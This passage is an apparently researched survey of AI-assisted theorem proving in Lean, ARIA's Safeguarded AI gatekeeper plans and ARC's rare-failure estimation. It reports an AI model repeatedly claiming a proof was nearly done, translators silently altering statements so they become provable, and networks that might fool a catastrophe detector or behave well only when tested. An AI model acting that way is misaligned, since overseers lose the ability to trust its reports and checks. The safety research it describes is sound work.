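They also had an idea for a proof, based on three deterministic summaries that are always available: a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y. The constant has an error of I(X;Y), the copy of X has an error of H(X|Y), and the copy of Y has an error of H(Y|X). The theorem would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these three. A reader showed that this approach could not work, using essentially the example of the 20-bit strings, where all three summaries have an error of ten bits and the ten shared bits have no error.

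Harwood and Gillen had no good leads left. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

### Lorell's month with the models

It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using the leading language models to translate mathematics into Lean and prove it there. On August 11, 2026, he published a Lean proof of the theorem with C = 1,771. He did not write the argument out in prose or try to explain where the number came from.

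Other people had tried the same thing and failed. One researcher who knew the problem well had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background. Fable claimed a similar result, but the researcher didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. For another week, Fable kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. By then it had found and fixed dozens of flaws in its own argument, and the researcher gave up, unable to tell how much of it was real. Someone else had been using their spare computing allowance on the problem each week without success. So the models of summer 2026 could find a proof, but success still depended partly on how people used them.

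A constant of 1,771 is too large to be of much practical use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 17.71 bits. When X and Y are both yes-or-no variables, this bound is useless, because a summary that never changes already has an error of at most one bit. For such variables, the theorem gives a tighter bound only when the stochastic error is below about 0.0006 bits.

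Once the Lean file was public, other people began lowering the constant. One contributor used Fable to lower it to 698. Another had Claude Opus 5 rebuild that version from a clean copy, which confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude also found that the main theorem in the file still had the old constant of 1,771, because nobody had yet connected it to the improved bound. Further work lowered the constant to 96, and the contributor who announced that bound was optimistic about reaching single digits soon. At 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits. For yes-or-no variables, that barely improves on a summary that never changes. A constant of 7 would reduce the maximum error to 0.07 bits, which would be much more useful.

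Contributors also looked for lower bounds on C. Lorell had expected the best possible constant to be about 1.838, because that number kept turning up in his numerical tests, much as 1.82 had in Harwood and Gillen's. A contributor then proved in Lean that C must be at least 1.948, so the numerical searches had evidently missed the worst cases. Harwood and Gillen had warned that their optimizer got stuck more often as X and Y took more values.

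Lean made it easy for this loose group to work together because members could build on a new bound without first judging whether the stranger or AI that produced it was competent.

### A stronger version that is false

One contributor was unhappy that the theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. The deterministic latent G could have a much worse mediation error than the stochastic latent Λ, as long as the sum stayed within the bound. They wanted a version in which G's mediation error is no larger than Λ's and G's redundancy error is at most a constant times Λ's. Another reader gave the question to Claude Opus 5, which found a counterexample.

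Let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability *q* = 0.1. The uncertainty about X once you know Y is

*h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits,*

so X and Y share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Now let the latent Λ reveal X one time in ten, at random, and stay blank the rest of the time. When it is blank, X and Y still share their 0.531 bits, so its mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531 ≈ 0.478. Its redundancy error is only a tenth of 0.469, or about 0.047, since it says something that Y does not settle only when it reveals X.

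A deterministic summary has to do at least as well on mediation. A constant summary fails because its mediation error is the full 0.531. The four possible pairs form a ring in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), where each pair shares a value of X or of Y with each neighbour. Any summary that isn't constant must assign different values to neighbours in at least two places on the ring. Each of these places adds at least half of 0.469 to the redundancy error, so the total is at least 0.469, which copying X achieves.

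| Summary | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ, which reveals X one time in ten | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| A copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The smallest redundancy error of any deterministic summary allowed under the stronger version is therefore ten times that of Λ. If Λ revealed X one time in a hundred, the ratio would be a hundred, so no constant can bound it. The theorem about the sum still holds in this example, because copying X gives a total error of 0.469, compared with 0.525 for Λ. Copying X gives the lower total however rarely Λ reveals X.

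The stronger version fails because a random latent can switch between revealing nothing and revealing X, and so get any mixture of their errors, while a deterministic summary is limited to one or the other. Claude also pointed out that the failure depends on a strict limit on G's mediation error. If that error may exceed Λ's by, say, 0.05 bits, the constant summary becomes acceptable whenever Λ reveals X rarely enough, and the ratio in this family of examples can no longer exceed about 10.6.

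It then suggested a replacement conjecture that the counterexample does not rule out, in which the mediation error has its own weight in the sum. Lorell's theorem is the case where that weight is one. Proposing a conjecture is a fuzzier task than proving one, and a model did it competently here, although a person had first said what was unsatisfactory about the existing theorem.

### Checking what was proved

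Lean guarantees that the proof is valid, but not that the formal statement is the one Lorell meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, treats translating a statement and finding its proof as separate problems for this reason. Several readers raised this concern as soon as Lorell's result appeared, and one had seen models add assumptions to a theorem to make it easier to prove.

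The evidence for this theorem was unusually good. Before Lorell announced his result, another researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture without using AI. After the announcement, the researcher connected Lorell's proof to this version with a small amount of extra code and ran it through comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. Lorell's proof therefore established two people's separate translations of the conjecture. Both people could still have misunderstood the conjecture in the same way, but it was only a few lines long and the community had discussed it for more than a year.

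Another reader had asked a team of AI models to check the file, and they approved it. The reader joked that it must be correct unless all the models were conspiring. Someone replied that the models could wrongly approve the file without conspiring, because a model that reads AI-written text might start to behave like the model that wrote it, including being ready to cheat. The independent human translation is much better evidence because it does not depend on any model's judgement.

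A later result went less smoothly. With a lot of help from GPT-5.6, a contributor extended the theorem from two observables to any number, with a constant that depends on that number. The contributor read the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them, and only later noticed that they described weak natural latents instead of the strong ones they had intended.

You can recover a weak natural latent from the observables even when any one of them is left out. You can recover a strong one from any single observable. For example, the bias of a die is a weak latent over a thousand rolls but not a strong one, because any 999 of the rolls give a good estimate of it, while a single roll gives very little information. With only two observables, leaving one out leaves exactly one, so the two definitions coincide. The difference appeared only when the contributor generalized the theorem,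 and an expert specifically checking the definitions missed it at first.

The contributor caught the mistake quickly and soon had Lean proofs for weak latents, strong latents and everything between them. The mistake was easy to fix because both definitions were already written down.

### How much the theorem helps

When Lorell published the proof, nobody could explain it, and he had not gone through its details carefully. A reader asked why such a simple statement had no simple proof. Perhaps some intermediate theory was missing, or the conjecture was not a natural one. Lorell did not know, but hoped a simpler proof would reveal the answer.

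This was one of his reasons for wanting a smaller constant. He reasoned that if the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true. The researcher who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as necessary understanding a proof with a small constant. The failed 2025 proof had seemed to offer this kind of insight. Its claim about merging overlapping values had surprised Wentworth and Lorell, and they had planned new work around it.

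Lorell also wanted a constructive proof, one that gives a method for finding G. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to search datasets for stochastic latents and then compute the deterministic latent behind each one. Knowing only that G exists doesn't help much with this. If X and Y have ten possible values each, there are 100 pairs of values and about 10¹¹⁵ ways to sort them into groups, too many for a computer to try.

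Opinions of the theorem's importance have also changed. Wentworth and Lorell had called it foundational and said its absence was holding up their work. A year later, one of the most active contributors admitted spending a lot of compute on the problem and finding it a fun challenge, but not thinking it particularly important to the natural abstraction programme compared with many other things.

The programme's history gives some support to the more modest view. When the proof failed in 2025, the main theorems of *Natural Latents* still held, because they apply directly to deterministic latents. But the paper lost the assurance that these theorems also cover every case where a stochastic latent exists. The new theorem restores that assurance, but its constant of 96 makes it useful only when the stochastic latent is very nearly exact.

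Other assumptions still stand between natural latents and a safe AI. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about X and Y, but people would most like to understand the concepts of an AI that predicts the world better than they do. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they see into X and Y. Wentworth and Lorell note that some sets of observables have no natural latent, and no one has yet proved whether anything like human wellbeing is a natural latent. Before attempting a proof in Lean, a researcher would have to judge which observations are relevant to wellbeing.

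### AI in the rest of agent theory

Wentworth is much less enthusiastic about working with language models than the theorem might suggest. Asked in 2026 how useful AI was for agent theory, he said that Lorell tried to hand a task to a model about once a day. The models were best, he said, at finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were almost always useless, and produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. They had sped up the pair's programming dramatically, though Wentworth thought they had mediocre taste there too.

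That account was mainly about models older than Fable. When asked whether Fable and another new model, Sol, were any different, the two researchers said they were still testing them. They said both models were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was too early to say anything about novel theory.

While trying to repair the 2025 proof, Wentworth and Lorell spent an evening discussing the problem with a language model. They then proved that the error from imposing both redundancy conditions in turn is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each one separately. The proof takes a few lines and uses a standard inequality. They were pleased with the result, and it slightly raised their opinion of the models, but it wasn't enough to repair the 2025 proof.

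Wentworth has since become more positive about proofs. He now thinks models can sometimes produce nontrivial numerical code and, with Lean and a fair amount of supporting software, nontrivial proofs. He compares these uses to maps and private messages on a smartphone, which he values while avoiding nearly everything else on the phone, and he still avoids many other uses of language models.

His two assessments are compatible, because proving the theorem was a crisp task by the time AI did it. People had spent years inventing natural latents, noticing that there were two versions, conjecturing how they were related and collecting numerical evidence for the conjecture. The models took weeks to supply a proof and, later, better constants and a counterexample.

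Other agent theorists also use AI for mathematics. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 project mentored by Richard Ngo, models people who sabotage themselves as players in a game against their own future or hypothetical selves. It defines new kinds of equilibrium to describe how such a person can get stuck in a bad outcome, even without the time-inconsistent preferences that usually explain self-sabotage. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI. The mathematics doesn't establish whether these equilibria describe real agents well, and unlike the conjecture about natural latents, that question has no formal statement for a model to prove.

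## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. The original plan was to let powerful AI systems run things like power grids if they first proved that their actions were safe. In November 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the £18 million strand meant to develop the machine learning for this, because he expected general-purpose models to gain the necessary skills anyway. He has turned out to be largely right for proofs about software, but proofs about the physical world also need accurate models and data, which better theorem proving does not provide.

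### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The programme builds on Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024. The framework has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose an AI will control the batteries that keep a national power grid stable.

The world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. For the grid, it might consist of equations for how the frequency responds to supply and demand. It must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should err towards including too many possibilities. Some uncertainties, such as tomorrow's wind speed, can be given probabilities. Where nobody can estimate probabilities, as with a saboteur's plans, the model lists a range of possible behaviours, and the AI must be safe whichever of them occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues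 suggest modelling people in general this way, because a program that accurately predicted human behaviour would amount to a human-level AI.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank above those. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

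The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the grid, that might be:

*P(frequency leaves the range 49.5–50.5 Hz, if the AI acts) − P(the same, if it does nothing) ≤ 0.000001*

A system can fully satisfy a specification like this and then has no reason to push further, unlike an AI that maximises an unlimited score. The people affected should ideally choose the acceptable level of risk together, since no theorem can determine it.

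The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification within the world model. Engineers can't trace every possible future of a grid, so they look for a certificate, a formula that assigns a number to each state of the grid. If the number is negative in every starting state and positive in every dangerous state, and nothing the controller does can make it rise, the grid can never reach a dangerous state. Finding such a formula may be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so an untrusted neural network can search for it. When no proof of complete safety exists, the framework also accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

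ARIA planned to combine the three components in a gatekeeper. An AI would propose an action or a control program, along with a proof that it met the specification. A small trusted program would check the proof and let the proposal go ahead only if the proof passed. If the proof failed, or if the grid later behaved in ways the world model didn't allow, a simpler backup controller would take over. Operators wouldn't need to understand how the AI worked, because the gatekeeper would check only its output.

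### What Dalrymple cancelled

According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the £18 million was for a single non-profit that would develop the critical machine-learning capabilities. A first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. The page also describes an early call for people who wanted to use the gatekeeper in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

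Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, showed the same trend. He now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to "come online soon by default". Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably not select any team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

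He also changed what the programme would try to demonstrate. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Their equipment once communicated over dedicated wires but now often uses the internet. He had come to think AI would change society sooner than he had assumed, so the programme had to be useful sooner. Engineers also get feedback faster in computing than in most other fields. He hoped AI companies would train their models on the programme's open-source tools, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

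By May 2026 Ammann had become the programme's director. Under her thesis, the £18 million moves to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. One planned tool is a database that can reject theorems submitted without a proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Teams will build critical software with AI's help and prove its main security properties. They will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results.

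Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The original programme hoped to bring about that agreement by showing that a gatekeeper could work. The new one aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, including AI that no gatekeeper controls. AI progress made the technical half of the old plan easier, but easier proofs will not make an unwilling developer put its models behind a gatekeeper.

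ARIA still aims to model the physical world. An earlier version of its *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory and probability, meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. The language has to describe systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most modern databases. The programme ends in late 2027, so the theorists have little time left to benefit from better AI.

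### From seL4 to AI-written proofs

Software is the easiest place to test the verification half of the plan. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, put the code at about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a system of 30 million lines, which is smaller than today's Linux kernel, would take about 38,000 person-years.

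HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether proofs like this could stop real attackers. Its engineers put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles and had professional hackers attack them. In one exercise, the hackers started with access to part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, and after six weeks they still could not disrupt its flight. The engineers had verified only critical components, including the ones that stopped an intruder in one part of the computer from reaching the rest. Ammann concludes that the approach works in principle and that the labour of writing proofs has been the main obstacle to using it on larger systems. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple changed course.

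In September 2025, AI was still far from removing that obstacle. The 27% success rate in Lean that Tegmark reported combined the results of nine models, and *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

A year later, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on entire codebases, using 43 adapted real software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. A project counted as solved only if the agent wrote the missing code and proved every specification. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. The agents struggled most when many parts of a program had to preserve the same property, because they worked on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas. They did best when they could replace a complicated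 algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications.

Then two companies published much larger results. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't require trusting the compiler, as the original seL4 proof did. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested code crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines, about 900 times as many as for seL4. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many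 programs use to read XML files.

In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, again down to machine instructions. The agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean.

The number of lines is a poor measure of difficulty, since AI-written proofs can be very repetitive. The results still support Dalrymple's decision, because ARIA would have been paying for an ability that AI companies were developing anyway. Within a year of the cancellation, a general-purpose model was producing proofs about real software on a scale that no team of people could match.

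*Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety. Secure software makes it harder for an AI to escape from a computer or take over a power station, but it does not affect what the AI is trying to do. An AI can also do harm through channels that its developers deliberately left open, such as giving advice.

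### Why trust concentrates in the specification

If a reliable program checks every proof, the remaining mistakes are mostly in the model of the system, the specification and the assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these parts as AI produces more proofs than people could read. Part of her programme therefore funds tools that help people write and review specifications, for instance by showing them unexpected cases that a draft would allow.

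Anthropic's project avoided most of this difficulty by using specifications that people had, in effect, already written. The libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The project turned these tests into formal statements that no input could cause a crash, and Claude proved them. This guarantee is valuable but narrow, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, Claude proved the stronger claim that the code follows the published standard for the format. People had agreed on that standard in 1996, but no comparable standard exists for an AI that advises a government.

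Even simple specifications leave gaps, as the one for the sorting program did. Ye and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a bank program that must give every new account a balance of zero. A program that did this and also deleted every other account would meet that specification. The missing condition is easy to think of because everybody knows how banks work. With a new kind of AI system, people may not know what they have left out until something goes wrong.

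AI can write specifications too, but its errors are hard to spot. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe a test in which researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The translator wrote the claim in Lean but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem. Every specially trained translator the researchers tested made silent corrections like this, and those best at formalizing true statements made the most.

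Translating a program into a formal model can also go wrong. When another group asked Claude to model etcd, a widely used database, Claude's model closely followed the textbook description of the algorithm etcd uses. It passed all the checks but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. In a third study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

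These errors matter less when the aim is to find bugs. An engineer at Anthropic recently had Claude formalize one of the company's programs, and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Engineers can test for a suspected bug in the real program, even if the formal model that led to it was wrong. They have no such check on a proof that no bugs remain, because the formal model may have omitted the part that contains one.

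AI can still help people check specifications. Ye and colleagues reviewed all of their specifications by hand, then allowed agents to submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. This exposed several errors the human reviewers had missed. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the real program and its formal model on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Both methods are good at finding contradictions between two things someone has already written down, but they don't catch a specification that is consistent and achievable but too weak. In the vericoding study, Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

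The problem is milder in pure mathematics, where people usually agree on the statement to be proved. Even there, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. It adds that nobody has yet run these tests systematically on many of OpenAI's October results.

### Dickson's objection

Critics have questioned the world-model half of the plan from the start. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. A proof about the physical world is therefore a proof about someone's model of it.

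His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

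The models needed to protect people from AI would be far more complicated. Dickson argues that proving a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterium-like cell, which the researchers chose because it had been simplified. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

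A simulation also needs to start from accurate data. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, after years of work. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a complete brain at the same resolution would need about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't tell you whether a molecule is toxic. That depends on the state of human cells, which researchers have to infer from observations.

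Dickson's last objection would apply even if the model were perfect. Someone who buys a DNA synthesis machine with a proof of safety can't easily verify that the proof applies to their machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Checking would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept for their own systems.

He accepts that better AI will help with theorem proving, but doubts that it will solve these problems in time. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, so he sees no reason why a large number of AI systems at their level should suddenly succeed. An AI far beyond human experts might, but the dangers would already have arrived by then.

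### The replies

Several people thought Dickson had chosen an unreasonably hard version of the problem. One pointed out that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, without simulating the human body. This project is much more realistic, and its proof would be largely about software, but the machine may accept a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

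Steve Omohundro replied that engineers already make reliable predictions about physical objects. The world has about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers have tested rules about loads and materials, and know when the rules apply. Those rules could be written in Lean, and an AI that designed a bridge could prove that it had followed them. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell down within the decade, but that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

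Bridges are good evidence that formal models work in established fields of engineering, but weaker evidence that they would help control powerful AI. AI failures may be too severe to learn from, and a powerful AI, unlike a river, could search for an assumption in the design that is slightly wrong.

Omohundro further denied that proofs require a complete simulation. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. You could calculate its position moment by moment, or you could use the fact that its total energy *E* never changes:

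*E = ½mv² + ½kx²*

Here *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from rest. The first term cannot be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. The certificate for the power grid uses the same idea. Another commenter thought a mind made of neural networks was very unlikely to have such a tidy property. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still build them to operate within provable limits.

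Those limits may be hard to state even when everything involved is software. A commenter who supports proof-carrying code gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and triggers an unknown bug in it. You can prove that your own program behaves as you intended, but to prove that it will never damage anyone else's, you would need an exact description of every other system it might contact. The commenter expected the problem to be much worse in biology.

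Omohundro argued that the known laws of physics completely describe everyday events, so the foundations for exact models already exist. His opponents replied that nobody can use those laws alone to work out how water freezes under high pressure. Scientists fill the gap between particle physics and everyday materials with approximations, and use measurements to decide which approximations work. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, the models that engineers use will depend on measurement for a long time.

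Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer, which is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Dickson writes as if supporters of the framework mostly want to guarantee a failure rate of zero, but it explicitly allows limits on probability. Suppose an AI has a proof of safety over *n* steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. Then the AI should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

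*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

This gives about 99.9% over 1,000 steps if *ε* is one in a million, but only about 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on *ε*, which the proof takes as given. Power grid operators can estimate *ε* from decades of records. Nobody has the relevant records for an AI that is changing the world in unprecedented ways, and the AI may steer towards situations where the model is wrong.

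They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This seems right, but the AI's own model might consist of billions of numbers in a neural network. A gatekeeper needs a model that people can inspect, and such a model may be harder to build than one that only predicts well.

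### What AI labour can supply

Dickson's objection is strongest where the work lacks data, but AI has already weakened it where the work lacks expert labour. The table divides the work for the grid controller by which of the two is lacking.

| Part of the work | What AI could do with existing information | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Draft the equations, combine published models, find cases where two models disagree | Measurements of the actual lines, batteries and customers |
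| Specification | Suggest conditions, find harmful actions that a draft permits | A decision about how much risk people will accept |
| Proof | Find a certificate, or an action that violates the specification | Very little, once the statement is right |
| Installation | Compare the software with the version in the proof | Inspection of the equipment on site |

Counterexamples are probably the most useful item in the middle column. If an AI found a way to black out a city in the model without breaking the specification, engineers would have a specific problem to fix. Engineers could also use disagreements between models to choose which measurement to make next, so AI labour can reduce the number of experiments even when it cannot replace them.

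Most of the missing measurements for the grid are ordinary engineering work, but in biology, when nobody has studied a question, even an AI that has read every paper needs someone to run the experiment. Automated laboratories could run more experiments at once, but they couldn't shorten a study that has to follow people for five years.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the framework's co-authors, favours having AI learn the world model. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is developing what he calls Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own. It would propose theories to explain its observations, estimate how likely each theory is to be true, and use them to answer questions. One use would be as a guardrail for a different AI, blocking any action that seemed too likely to cause harm. In simplified form, it would calculate

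*P(harm | action, data) = sum over theories T of P(harm | action, T) × P(T | data)*

Suppose the data leave a 98% chance that a new chemical is harmless and a 2% chance that it kills half of those exposed. Anyone exposed then has a 1% risk of death (0.02 × 0.5), and the guardrail should refuse to approve the chemical even though it is probably safe. A system that considered only the most likely theory, that the chemical is harmless, would approve it.

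There are far too many possible theories to add up one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a neural network could learn to sample theories in proportion to their probability, and expect its estimates to approach the correct ones as it gets more computing power. This would be an advantage over a fixed model, because the guardrail could keep improving while in use. More computing power would not help if two theories fit all the existing data equally well but disagreed about whether an action is deadly. The guardrail would then have to refuse the action until someone made the measurement that distinguished the theories.

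LawZero's approach also gives up one attraction of the gatekeeper, which is that a small program can check a proof. Its probabilities come from a large neural network, and the people relying on them need to know that the network's errors are small. To rescue the world-model half of ARIA's original plan, LawZero would have to show that the estimates stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, including ones a capable AI has chosen because the network gets them wrong. Tests can provide some evidence of this, but a guarantee would require a mathematical understanding of what the network computes.

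## The Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, is trying to develop that kind of understanding. Its researchers want to predict how a network will behave by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running it on examples. They would then use the analysis to train the network to behave well even in situations that never came up in training. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back to lead the organisation, which he expects to grow rapidly. He previously led alignment research at OpenAI and AI safety at a US government institute.

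Two large companies have moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work on more immediately useful problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift partly to newer models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Christiano also wants to look inside the models, but he is aiming for a full explanation.

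### Estimating rare failures

ARC used to work on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, which meant finding a way to get an AI to report what it knew. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of an AI that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the AI may predict normal footage even though it has worked out that something is wrong. The account describes ARC's idea as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments.

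The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current goal is easier to measure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates whether an output is dangerous. They then search for inputs that set off the detector and train the network to respond safely to them. A network smarter than the detector might fool it, and even a perfect detector is little help if catastrophes are too rare to find by testing random inputs.

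Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

*10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸*

You would need about 10¹⁸ random trials to see one, or about 32 years at a billion trials per second. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million trials, so all three would take three million trials, or three milliseconds at the same speed.

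The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore needs an explanation of the network that shows how its parts are related.

People wouldn't have to understand this explanation. ARC imagines that it would be written in a formal language and might be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm called an estimator would use it to calculate the probability.

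### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator which, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. To state the rest precisely, let M(c, x) be the network's output for a context c and a random input x, and let G(c) be the estimator's answer for that context. For any tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its answers must satisfy

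*average over c of [G(c) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of [variance over x of M(c, x)]*

The right-hand side is the squared error you would expect from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network and must be as accurate as an average of 10,000 outputs. The contexts are needed because, if the estimator had to find only one number, the explanation could just be that number.

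A method that only did as well as sampling would not be enough to find an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. But ARC expects that if a method could match sampling on every network, including those with little structure to exploit, it would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC uses often but can't yet define formally. Roughly, it must not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tested. Ordinary statistics would put the average close to 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would instead give 100/2ⁿ, because it would keep the predicted average of 0 for the unchecked inputs until it received an explanation of why the network always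 outputs 1. This would be too cautious for an opinion poll, but it makes sense for a network that may have learned to behave well whenever someone is testing it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to build its explanation of a neural network while the network is training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone scrambled a network in this way, nobody could explain it from its finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) therefore proposes recording each new piece of structure as training adds it. If finding the explanation took as much computing as training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

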